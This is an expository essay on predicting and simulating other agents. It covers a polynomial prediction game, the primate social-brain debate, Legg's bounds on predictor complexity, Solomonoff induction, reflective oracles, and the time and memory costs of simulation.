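# Modelling Other Minds, and the Resource Limits on What a Mind Can Learn

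## Prediction, simulation and the idea that intelligence is modelling others

To model another mind is to have a description of it, in a brain or a computer, that can be used to predict what it will do. A poker player does this with an opponent, and so does a chess program that predicts a weak human player's next move. Computer scientists, game theorists and psychologists have all studied how far such modelling can go. Three questions recur in their work: whether a more capable agent can model a less capable one, whether a system can simulate something more complex than itself, and how limits on storage and computation restrict what any learner can learn. Below, "predictor" means the system that predicts, and "target" means the system whose behaviour it predicts.

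### A game with polynomials

The forum post *more on predicting agents* contains a toy version of the first question. According to the post, predicting an agent requires observations of it and the capacity to model it accurately enough. In the post's example, an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree k, a formula in which the highest power of the time t is the k-th. A predictor watches the agent and fits polynomials of degree up to j. The predictor can in principle get everything right if j is greater than k, but it will mostly be wrong if j is smaller.

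Suppose the target plays t squared, so that its moves are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on. A predictor limited to straight lines sees the points (0,0) and (1,1), draws the line through them and predicts 2 at t = 2, where the target plays 4. A predictor that can represent quadratics is no better off after two observations, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. It needs the third, (2,4). Then only one curve of degree two or less remains, and it gives 9 at t = 3 and the right answer ever after. The post contrasts j > k with j < k and skips the case between them, but this is that case, and j equal to k already suffices: k + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree k. (Shane Legg proved a result of roughly this shape for programs in place of polynomials.)

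But spare capacity can also leave a prediction undetermined. If a predictor can also represent cubics, every formula of the form t² + c·t(t − 1)(t − 2) fits the same three observations perfectly. At t = 3 these formulas give 9 + 6c, which can be any number. The predictor must either wait for a fourth observation or have some built-in preference for simple formulas. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* has a related result for AI agents. It derives bounds on what a competent agent will do in unfamiliar situations, given only observations of it, and shows that the bounds are tight, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

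The straight-line predictor also does better than it might seem to. If it redraws its line through the two latest points at every turn, it predicts 2, 7 and 14 where the target plays 4, 9 and 16, and it is always short by exactly 2. From t = 15 onwards that error is less than one per cent, which is small enough for many purposes. The post allows for this by requiring only "sufficient accuracy". The threshold for that could be set on the distance between predicted and true probabilities, or on how much the errors harm the predictor. So a predictor simpler than its target can do well without ever being exact, and whether it "can model" the target depends on where one sets the threshold.

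The author generalizes from the game, suggesting that one way to think about relative intelligence is as one agent's capacity to predict another. An agent that can predict its rival, while the rival cannot predict it, may have a decisive strategic advantage. This capacity depends on speed as well as expressive power. A predictor that has the right formula but needs an hour to evaluate it is useless against a target that moves every minute.

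Commenters under the post raised two serious objections. The first is that an agent can make itself harder to "outsmart" by behaving more randomly, at the expense of its own goals. By this measure, nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator, which is not intelligent at all. Another commenter qualifies this slightly by pointing out that random play is sometimes good play. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to pick each move with probability one third. An agent with no source of true randomness could compute pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from a fixed program, in a way that others would need a lot of computation to reproduce. A clever agent might therefore want to be unpredictable, but this doesn't make unpredictability a good measure of intelligence.

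The second objection is that an agent who can predict another perfectly may still be less intelligent, because it may not use the prediction well. Suppose Alice favours teamwork, Bob favours independence, and each knows this about the other. Both predict perfectly, but each thinks their own way is better, and at most one of them is right. Alice could try to match Bob by copying him, but she would have to know what he would do in her position, which is different from knowing what he will do in his own. The polynomial game survives both objections as an account of when prediction is possible, but not as a definition of intelligence.

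### Three things that "modelling" can mean

Suppose a target plays rock-paper-scissors at random, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A predictor that knows these odds should guess rock every round, and it will be right half the time. This is statistical prediction, and if the target is truly random, knowing more about it can't improve the predictor's accuracy.

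Imitation is a different skill from prediction. An imitator behaves like its target, so here it would play rock, paper and scissors in the proportions 2:1:1, and over a long record nobody could tell the two players apart. But their moves would match in only three rounds out of eight (a quarter of the rounds for rock, and a sixteenth each for paper and scissors). The system that always guesses rock is right half the time, so it is the better predictor, but it is a terrible imitator. A test that counts matching moves and a test in which judges try to spot the copy can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

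Exact simulation is stricter than either because it requires reproducing every step or output of the target. No one can do this if the target is truly random. But if a pseudorandom program generates the target's moves, anyone who has the program and its starting number can run it and predict every move. The same record of play can therefore be wholly predictable to an observer who has them and only half predictable to one who doesn't.

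### Programs, bits and networks

A program is a list of instructions that a machine can carry out. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on a tape. He showed that one such machine, given the right program on its tape, could carry out any computation that any other such machine could. This is called a universal computer, and ordinary laptops are universal too, apart from their finite memory. It follows, as Agüera y Arcas and Manyika write in *AI Is Evolving*, that any computer, biological or technological, can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. The second and third of the opening questions are largely about what happens when time or memory runs short.

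The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can have such a program. The digits of π have low complexity even though they look patternless, because a short program generates them.

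Entropy, by contrast, is a property of a source of outcomes, not of a single string. It is the average unpredictability per outcome, where an outcome of probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits. The biased player above has an entropy of 1.5 bits per move (½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2), against about 1.58 for a player who picks all three moves equally often. The bias raises the best guesser's success rate from a third to a half but reduces the entropy by only about a twentieth.

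A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, and training changes them gradually to improve the network's outputs. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. People then use it to write by having it repeatedly pick a likely token and add it to the text, so much of its use is closer to imitation than to the statistical prediction it was trained to do.

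### Did intelligence evolve for modelling others?

The idea that intelligence is linked to predicting other agents appeared earlier in biology. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey came to it by asking why apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) could find nothing in their wild lives that seemed to require such ability. The gorillas he had watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plentiful food, few predators and little to do but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees' use of sticks to fish for termites looks ingenious, but they learn it by trial and error or by copying an older animal.

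Humphrey proposed that social life is what taxes an animal's intelligence. His example was Robinson Crusoe, whose real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived. An animal in a complex group gains from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring the others in it, so it has to work out what they will probably do, using evidence that changes partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to looking ahead in chess along a branching tree of moves and replies. Because the animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, any heritable gain in outwitting them spreads, and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. He called this a ratchet, and expected it to stop when social arguments took too long to settle. In the terms of the polynomial game, j is close to k for Humphrey's animals, because each is about as complex as the neighbours it has to predict, and evolution raises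 both numbers together.

He admitted that the idea lacked a test. In a postscript he credited Alison Jolly, whose 1966 paper on lemurs had anticipated parts of it, and noted that if the idea was right, species with more complex social lives should be more intelligent. Wolves and orang-utans already looked like exceptions, and there were no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence.

In *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, Robin Dunbar (1998) began with the brain's energy use. The adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so it must bring some benefit that offsets this. He divided the volume of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that researchers associate with reasoning, by the volume of the rest of the brain, and used average group size as his measure of social complexity. He found that this ratio correlated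 with group size but with none of the ecological measures he tested, such as the share of fruit in the diet and the size of the range. Stout (2018), in *Human Brain Evolution*, credits this comparative work with making the social brain hypothesis the consensus view.

Dunbar called group size a rather crude measure, but his choice of brain measure is open to a stronger objection. In his regression over 24 primate species, the neocortex ratio was the only one of nine brain measures to predict group size significantly, and he kept it because it was the best predictor. He reported that the alternatives gave nearly the same results, but choosing the measure that best fits a hypothesis tends to make the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

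A later, much larger comparison reached the opposite conclusion. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eating ones after correction for body size and shared ancestry, and that several measures of social life, including group size, did not predict brain size. They compared more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017).

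The two sides may disagree partly because they measured different things. Dunbar looked at the neocortex, while DeCasien and colleagues looked at the whole brain. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, took 40 species and ran every combination of six common predictors, so each predictor appeared in 32 models per brain measure. For the whole brain, fruit in the diet was significant in 26 of the 32 models and female group size in 4. For the neocortex, fruit was significant in none and female group size in all 32. They could also reverse the 2017 findings by changing the data. Newer diet figures made the effect of fruit non-significant, and a different set of brain measurements made group size significant. The best-known offshoot of the hypothesis is "Dunbar's number", the 150 people that supposedly mark the cognitive limit of a human group. With updated data and a correction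 for ancestry, the estimate fell to 22, with a 95 per cent prediction interval from far below one person to about 310 million.

Later work has mostly supported a role for both factors. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a model in which species adapt gradually, and found that more complex social life went with larger brains and a leafy diet with smaller ones. They suspect the smaller brains reflect the demands of digesting leaves more than the mental challenge of finding fruit. Body mass explains around 80 per cent of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the remainder, so the dispute is over roughly 6 per cent of the total. The social account has less support outside the primates. *Why big brains?* links brain size in carnivores to ecological variables,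 and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* does the same for squid and octopuses.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has brought the idea to a new audience. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he argued that much of intelligence is social and requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know and intend. His later book, as presented in Closer To Truth's *What Is Intelligence?*, goes further and treats prediction and intelligence as equivalent. This is close to the forum post's claim, and the random number generator and Alice and Bob examples raise much the same problems for it, unless "prediction" also includes choosing well.

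Agüera y Arcas states the evolutionary half of the argument more firmly than the data support. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that primate intelligence scaled with group size, "not habitat difficulty", and cite only Dunbar's 1998 article for it. The link to group size is defensible, but comparisons since 2017 have cast doubt on the claim that intelligence did not scale with habitat difficulty. Even a solid correlation between brain size and group size would be only indirect evidence about prediction, because neither measures how often one animal correctly anticipates another. In 1976 Humphrey called for a laboratory test that would measure this, in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to a partner whose behaviour kept changing in response. He suggested that the partner might be a computer-controlled robot.

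## Proofs about how complex a predictor must be

The polynomial game has a counterpart that uses programs instead of polynomials. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how long a program must be to predict what other programs will do. Some program generates an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor receives the symbols so far and must always name a next one. Legg measures the sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

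A predictor "learns to predict" a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more errors. It may make any finite number of errors first, and there need not be a way to tell which error is the last. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. This strengthens his negative results, because a predictor that cannot exist with unlimited resources cannot exist with limited ones either.

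All his bounds hold only up to a constant, a fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language but not on the target. They describe how the length of a predictor must grow as its targets become more complex. They can't show whether a particular 500-bit program can predict a particular 600-bit one.

### Simple predictors for complex targets

Every computable sequence has a predictor about as simple as the sequence itself. The predictor consists of the shortest program that generates the sequence and a routine that counts the symbols received so far. It runs the generator for one symbol more than it has received and outputs that symbol as its prediction. It is longer than the generator only by the counting routine. It never makes an error, but it learns nothing, because the generator is built in from the start.

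A predictor can also be far simpler than its target. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by 0s forever almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, as do the tosses alone. But the program "always predict 0" makes about half a million errors and then never makes another. A short program also works if the million tosses repeat forever. It can look for the shortest repeating pattern that fits everything so far and predict that the pattern will continue. It stops making errors soon after the tosses begin to repeat, because the repetition rules out the wrong patterns.

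In both cases the predictor doesn't need to contain the complicated part of the target, because it can wait for that part to pass or store it as it appears. The same is true of the coefficients in the polynomial game. Even if each has a million digits, a predictor that can represent the right degree will calculate them from a few observations. Legg therefore defines a second measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that can learn to predict a sequence. For the repeating tosses this length is tiny, although their Kolmogorov complexity is about a million.

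### Flipping every prediction

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any predictor, a diagonal argument constructs a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first prediction, and each later symbol is the opposite of what it predicts after seeing the symbols so far. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor.

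One predictor starts with 0 and then repeats the last symbol. We can build a sequence it always gets wrong by making each symbol the opposite of its prediction. It first predicts 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next symbol is 0, and so on, giving 1010… A slightly longer program, "start with 1, then predict the opposite of the last symbol", predicts this sequence perfectly. But flipping that program's predictions gives 0000…, which the first predictor gets entirely right.

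Combining the two rules doesn't help. Suppose a predictor follows whichever rule has made fewer errors so far, and uses the repeating rule when they are tied. Flipping its predictions gives 11001100… The repeating rule is wrong about every odd-numbered symbol and the alternating rule about every even-numbered one, and the combined predictor always follows the rule that is about to be wrong.

The argument is older than Legg's paper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces it to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a general logic of induction. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, trace it instead to Michael Scriven, who imagined a chooser who does the opposite of whatever a predictor expects, and argued from this that humans are innately unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson refuted him with a proof that relies implicitly on the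 halting problem: no program can decide in general whether another program will ever stop. Legg added a count of bits to show that the sequence that defeats a simple predictor is itself simple.

The same argument applies to randomised predictors. Suppose a predictor predicts 1 with probability 70 per cent. The flipping program can't predict each random choice, but it can simulate the predictor for long enough to estimate that probability, and then write 0. The predictor then has a 30 per cent chance of being right at that step. It does best by choosing both symbols with equal probability, which makes it right half the time.

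### The price of covering every target

The flipped sequence also limits a predictor that only has to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor can't learn its own flipped sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. But the flipped sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n, which is Legg's main theorem.

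He also shows that a predictor of about this size exists. It runs all programs of up to n bits, keeps those whose output matches the symbols so far, and predicts whatever the first of them produces next. Some programs eventually stop producing output, though, and because of the halting problem the predictor can't distinguish these from slow ones. Legg therefore builds in one number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough symbols to include the next one. Once the sequence so far is long enough, only the h programs that produce output forever can reach that length, and the wrong ones among them have already failed to match the sequence.

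There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so writing h in a form that a program can read takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the predictor. The lower and upper bounds are therefore very close. But the proof doesn't show how to find h, and no program can compute it for every n, because that would solve the halting problem.

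Legg gets an analogous result for any measure of complexity on which flipping a single bit adds little, including measures that count time or memory. A program that generates the flipped sequence does what the predictor does and then changes one symbol, so it needs barely more time or memory per symbol than the predictor does.

Legg then uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show a limit on what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Gödel's theorem is that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program would contain only the axioms, a search routine and the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write down even if n is a million.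 If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor, but by the main theorem the predictor has no description much shorter than n bits. So for large enough n no such proof exists, even though the predictors exist. He puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

Legg concludes from this that elegant and highly general computable theories of prediction do not exist, and that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both conclusions to reinforcement learners, programs that learn to act so as to earn rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. The conclusion about proofs rules out only proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a high complexity. It is still possible to prove that a predictor learns some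 other large and useful class of sequences, and Legg's paper contains such a proof for sequences that a program can compute quickly.

### What the theorem implies about minds

The theorem concerns predictors that must learn every target up to some complexity, whereas anyone who wants to predict another person has one target. It therefore does not imply that a mind can only predict minds simpler than itself. "Always predict 0", for example, is a simple predictor that learns an extremely complex target. A complex predictor can also fail on a simple target. A program that repeatedly outputs the same million memorised coin tosses has a complexity of about a million and never learns 0000… If a mind works like a computable predictor, it follows only that there is some target about as complex as itself that it will never learn, and this target need not resemble any mind it will meet.

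Some single targets do require a complex predictor. Legg constructs one with the method that produced 11001100… above, but with a pool of every predictor shorter than n bits instead of two rules. A combined predictor follows whichever member of the pool has made the fewest errors so far, and each bit of the target is the opposite of what it predicts. The member being followed is therefore wrong at every step. If a member stopped making errors, the combined predictor would eventually follow it permanently, and it would then be wrong again, so every member must keep making errors forever. No predictor shorter than n bits can learn this target, although the target's complexity is only about n plus a logarithmic term.

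These hard targets are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose n-th symbol some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one whose output matches the symbols seen so far. An agent that spends a bounded amount of computation on each move needs far fewer steps than this limit allows, provided its surroundings are also easy to compute, so the length of the predictor is hardly an obstacle to learning to predict it.

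Although this predictor is small, after only 100 symbols it needs up to about 2²⁰² steps, or 6 followed by 60 zeros, to make its next prediction. The flipping argument doesn't contradict its success, because the sequence that flips its predictions takes too long to compute to belong to the class it can learn. Any predictor that has to answer quickly will fail on some target that can be computed almost as quickly. Legg notes that limiting only the target's computation time makes the problem trivial, and suggests that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the target and the predictor and also account for how fast the predictor learns.

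A predictor can also do better if some targets are likelier than others. Brand and Dowe study a game in which one player tries to copy the other's bit in each round, while the other tries to avoid being copied. Suppose the evader picks its strategy at random, with fixed odds, from the programs that always halt. Whatever the odds, some finite list of programs has at least a 99 per cent chance of including the evader's. The copier can store this list and play as the first program would until it makes an error, then switch to the second, and so on. If the evader's program is on the list, the copier eventually stops making errors. The list may need to be very long, and the evader could use the same method against a copier that picked its program with fixed odds. But this is closer to predicting other people than Legg's requirement of success on every target, because people are not a random sample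 of programs.

### A predictor that no computer can run

Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that a computer can run. It therefore doesn't cover Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that no computer can run. The method treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one.) The prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. After each symbol, the method multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to the symbol, so a program that gave it zero probability drops out.

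The guarantee for a mixture of this kind has a short proof, which Sterkenburg gives. A predictor's loss on each symbol is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that symbol, so the loss is zero if it was certain of the symbol and one bit if it gave the symbol a probability of one half. The mixture gives any string at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that a given L-bit program gives it. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that program's by more than L bits, however long the sequence is. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, that program's loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

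This predictor has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, which would contradict Legg's theorem if a computer could run it. No computer can, because some of the programs stall and there is no general way to find out which. Solomonoff's version includes the stalling programs so that a computer can still approximate the probability of any string from below, with estimates that never fall. But a prediction is one such probability divided by another, and estimates of a ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg uses a second flipping argument to show that predictions can't be approximated from below. The procedure feeds the predictor 1s until the rising estimate of the next 1's probability passes one half, then inserts a 0, and repeats. If predictions could be approximated from below, this would generate a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong infinitely often, which is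 impossible because the predictor learns every computable sequence.

According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Solomonoff hoped that his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop improving the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole system is a computable predictor, and a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts will defeat it. Brand and Dowe report that Solomonoff himself accepted that a method which learns everything must be incomputable. An approximation can't have the full guarantee, but it can still be useful because the sequences it fails on may not be the ones that matter.

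Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, though people often cite it as a justification. Solomonoff induction's guarantee depends on every hypothesis having some positive weight, and any computable way of assigning such weights gives a guarantee of the same form. The weights affect how much the predictor loses before it learns a given target, and Solomonoff's choice gives shorter programs better bounds. But which programs are short depends on the programming language, and there is no neutral language.

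Another approach is to keep the predictor computable but require less of it. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) starts from the same obstacle, that no computable predictor can match every other computable predictor on every sequence, and compares its predictor only with primitive recursive ones. These are programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins, so they always halt. The class is very large and includes everything a program can compute in 2ⁿ steps. Legg had already pointed out that a simple predictor can learn all primitive recursive sequences.

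### From sequences to agents

All these results treat the target as a fixed string of symbols, which leaves out much of what one would want from a model of an agent. A chess player's moves in one game form such a string, but they depend on the opponent's moves, so the same player would have produced a different string against another opponent. A predictor that makes no errors on one game may be unable to predict how the player would have answered moves that never came up. Similarly, a predictor that matches Bob's actual behaviour may be unable to predict what Bob would do in Alice's position.

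Truly random surroundings cause a further problem, because the combined record of what the agent sees and does is then not a computable sequence, even if the agent follows a trivial rule. Suppose every odd-numbered bit comes from the world and the agent simply repeats it as the next bit. This rule holds whatever the odd bits are. Yet *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn it. They used the predictor's own predictions to choose odd bits for which the probability it gave the correct even bit did not converge to one. A corrected version, in which the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to one, does learn all computable rules of this kind.

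Kusum uses a somewhat different predictor to extend this to rules that give only probabilities, or only upper and lower limits on them. She proves an upper bound on the expected total of the predictor's squared errors, where each error is the distance from the permitted range. The bound depends on the length of the rule's description, not on the complexity of the unpredictable surroundings. This setting suits modelling an agent better than Legg's does, because it separates the agent's complexity from that of everything the agent reacts to.

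An agent may also react to the predictor or be a copy of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the resulting difficulty the grain of truth problem. Agents that learn about each other need to start by giving some probability to each other's true behaviour. Solomonoff's predictor uses only hypotheses that are computable in a certain sense, and its own predictions are not computable in that sense. An agent built on it therefore falls outside the set of hypotheses that its copy uses.

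*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proposes a solution. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that can themselves consult the same oracle. It avoids the contradiction in the flipping argument because it may answer at random when the true probability lies exactly on the threshold in the question. Suppose a program asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction.

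The predictor Kusum studies uses such an oracle, and any program that can consult the oracle can compute the predictor's predictions as accurately as needed. Hypotheses built from those predictions therefore stay within the class the predictor considers, whereas with Solomonoff's method they can fall outside it. As a result, the predictor Kusum studies can learn about systems that contain predictors like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same framework for agents that also predict their own actions.

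Reflective oracles exist mathematically, and some are limit computable. This means a program can produce guesses that approach the true value of each of the oracle's probabilities, but the program doesn't report how close each guess is, so limit computability is not enough to run the oracle. Legg considered giving his predictors an oracle but rejected the idea because it would make them even less realistic.

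## Proofs about simulating oneself or a larger system

Legg's theorem limits how short a very general predictor's program can be, but a predictor can also have less memory than its target or run more slowly. Whether a system can simulate something more complex than itself depends on whether "more complex" means having a longer program, more memory or more speed. A simple machine can run a program far longer than its own description if it has somewhere to store the program. Without outside help, it can't reproduce a target that passes through more states than it has. With enough extra time, it can manage with surprisingly little memory, but then it finishes long after the target does. These points concern exact simulation, which most predictions don't require.

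### Long programs on simple machines

A universal computer can have a very short list of rules because everything specific to the machine it simulates is data on its tape. At each step, it reads the other machine's rules from the tape, finds the one that applies and updates a stored copy of that machine's memory. The simulated machine's rules can run to a million lines even if the universal computer's own rules fit on half a page. The physicist Stephen Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* that a universal system can therefore emulate systems whose construction is more complicated than its own.

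Rule 110 is an extreme case of a simple system that can carry out any computation if it starts in a suitable state. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1.

The automaton's rule and starting row together still describe whatever it simulates, so their combined length can't be much less than the target's Kolmogorov complexity.

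### What a fixed memory rules out

A machine with m bits of memory and no external tape has only 2ᵐ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, each state determines the next. Within 2ᵐ steps it must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever.

A 3-bit machine has only 8 states, so it can't reproduce all 16 values of a 4-bit counter that runs from 0 to 15 and starts again. It couldn't even reproduce the flashing of a lamp that the counter turned on once every 16 steps, because none of the machine's cycles is longer than 8 steps. Better programming can't change this, because the limit depends only on the number of states.

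A simulator needs only enough memory to distinguish the states the target visits, which may be far fewer than the target's memory allows. One bit is enough to simulate a billion-bit computer that only alternates between two states. The argument also fails if the simulator isn't closed. If the 3-bit machine can read the counter's display, it can predict the next value by adding one to the current value, without storing anything. Someone who predicts another person is usually in this position, because they can look at the person again before each prediction.

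Because every finite system eventually repeats itself, its fate is knowable in principle. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, notes that the fate of a pattern on a finite grid can always be found within a bounded number of steps. But the bound is the number of possible arrangements, which for 300 cells with two colours is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

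### The cost in time

A universal machine usually takes longer than the machine it simulates, because for every simulated step it has to look up a rule and find the right place on its tape. In 1966 F. C. Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a two-tape machine can simulate t steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in about t log t steps. Simpler machines tend to be slower. Neary (2008) presented the smallest universal machines then known that can simulate t steps in about t² steps.

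Suppose the target runs for a trillion steps at a billion steps per second, which takes about 17 minutes. At the same speed and ignoring constant factors, the two-tape method needs about 40 trillion steps, or 11 hours. The t² method needs 10²⁴ steps, which would take over 30 million years.

For some targets, a simulator can save this time by calculating the result faster. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that this can't work for every target, because machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For instance, some problems can be solved in n² steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in n steps.

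The proof uses the flipping argument with a time limit. A slow program takes another program's text as input, runs that program on that text for up to n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that always answers within about n steps can match the slow program on every input, because the two disagree when given the fast program's own text. Simulating a program takes longer than running it directly, so this proof works only if the two time limits differ by more than a logarithmic factor.

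The theorem therefore doesn't rule out modest savings in time. A machine that packs several symbols into one can cut its running time by any constant factor, apart from the time it needs to read the input. The theorem also implies only that the fast program fails on some inputs, so a predictor with much less time than its target may still be right about nearly all of the target's behaviour.

### Using time to save memory

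A simulator can also make up for a lack of memory by taking more time. A machine that runs for t steps can write on up to t cells of each tape, so the obvious simulation needs about t cells. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this to about t/log t. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that on the order of √(t log t) cells are enough to simulate any machine with a fixed number of tapes. If we ignore constant factors, simulating a trillion steps takes about 25 billion cells with the 1975 method and about 6.3 million with the new one.

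The simulation divides the target's run into blocks of b steps. Computing a block requires only the pieces of tape the target used during it, as earlier blocks left them. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, so the calculation forms a tree with the last block at the top and up to about t/b levels below it. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz lets the levels share memory, so that each adds only about log b cells. If the simulation instead kept b cells of intermediate results for each level, it would need t cells and save nothing. In the example, blocks of 6.3 million steps give about 158,000 levels, which add roughly 3.6 million cells to the 6.3 million needed for a single block.

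The simulation takes an enormous amount of time, partly because it doesn't keep most of its results and has to recompute the same blocks many times. The movements of the target's reading heads determine which blocks depend on which, and the simulation has no room to record these movements for the whole run. It therefore tries the possible patterns of movement one after another and discards the inconsistent ones. A head can move one block left, move one block right or stay where it is, so for each tape there are up to 3¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with about 75,000 digits.

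None of this contradicts the counting argument about fixed memory. Even 6.3 million bits allow far more than a trillion states, and the simulation only has to produce the final yes-or-no answer, without holding the target's whole tape at once. The theorem doesn't yet cover ordinary computers in general, because they can jump to any address in memory. Williams can extend it to them only when the order in which a program visits its memory is easy to calculate in advance.

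Combined with a flipping argument, the theorem also implies that some problems can be solved with s bits of memory but not in, say, s¹·⁹⁹ steps. So a target that uses little memory can still take a long time to simulate.

### Shortcuts and computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if every way of predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself. Many systems can be predicted in fewer steps. For example, some cellular automata produce patterns that repeat or contain smaller copies of themselves, and Wolfram shows how to calculate the colour of a cell in these patterns after a million steps using only 20 steps. The work grows with the number of binary digits in the step number, and 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits.

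Wolfram's argument that other systems have no such shortcut starts from the fact that a universal system can emulate any system used to predict it. He concludes that a predictor that could always outrun the universal system would also have to outrun itself.

This argument is nearly a proof, but it ignores that the universal system emulates the predictor at less than the predictor's full speed. If the emulation is 40 times slower, a predictor that is only ten times faster than the universal system leads to no contradiction. A contradiction follows only if the predictor's speed advantage exceeds the emulation's slowdown, and the time hierarchy theorem makes this precise.

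Universality also doesn't prevent shortcuts for particular starting patterns. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, is universal. The online essay *Simulation Inferences* describes an algorithm called Hashlife that can still speed it up enormously by storing and reusing repeated patterns.

A stronger result is known for Rule 110. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proves that predicting a cell's state after t steps is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Direct simulation takes about t² updates if a computer does them one at a time, or t rounds if it updates all the cells at once. For t = 1,000, that is about a million updates or a thousand rounds. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) gives the general version of this count for grids of any dimension.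 If parallel computers could cut the t rounds to roughly a power of log t, they could do the same for every other problem solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

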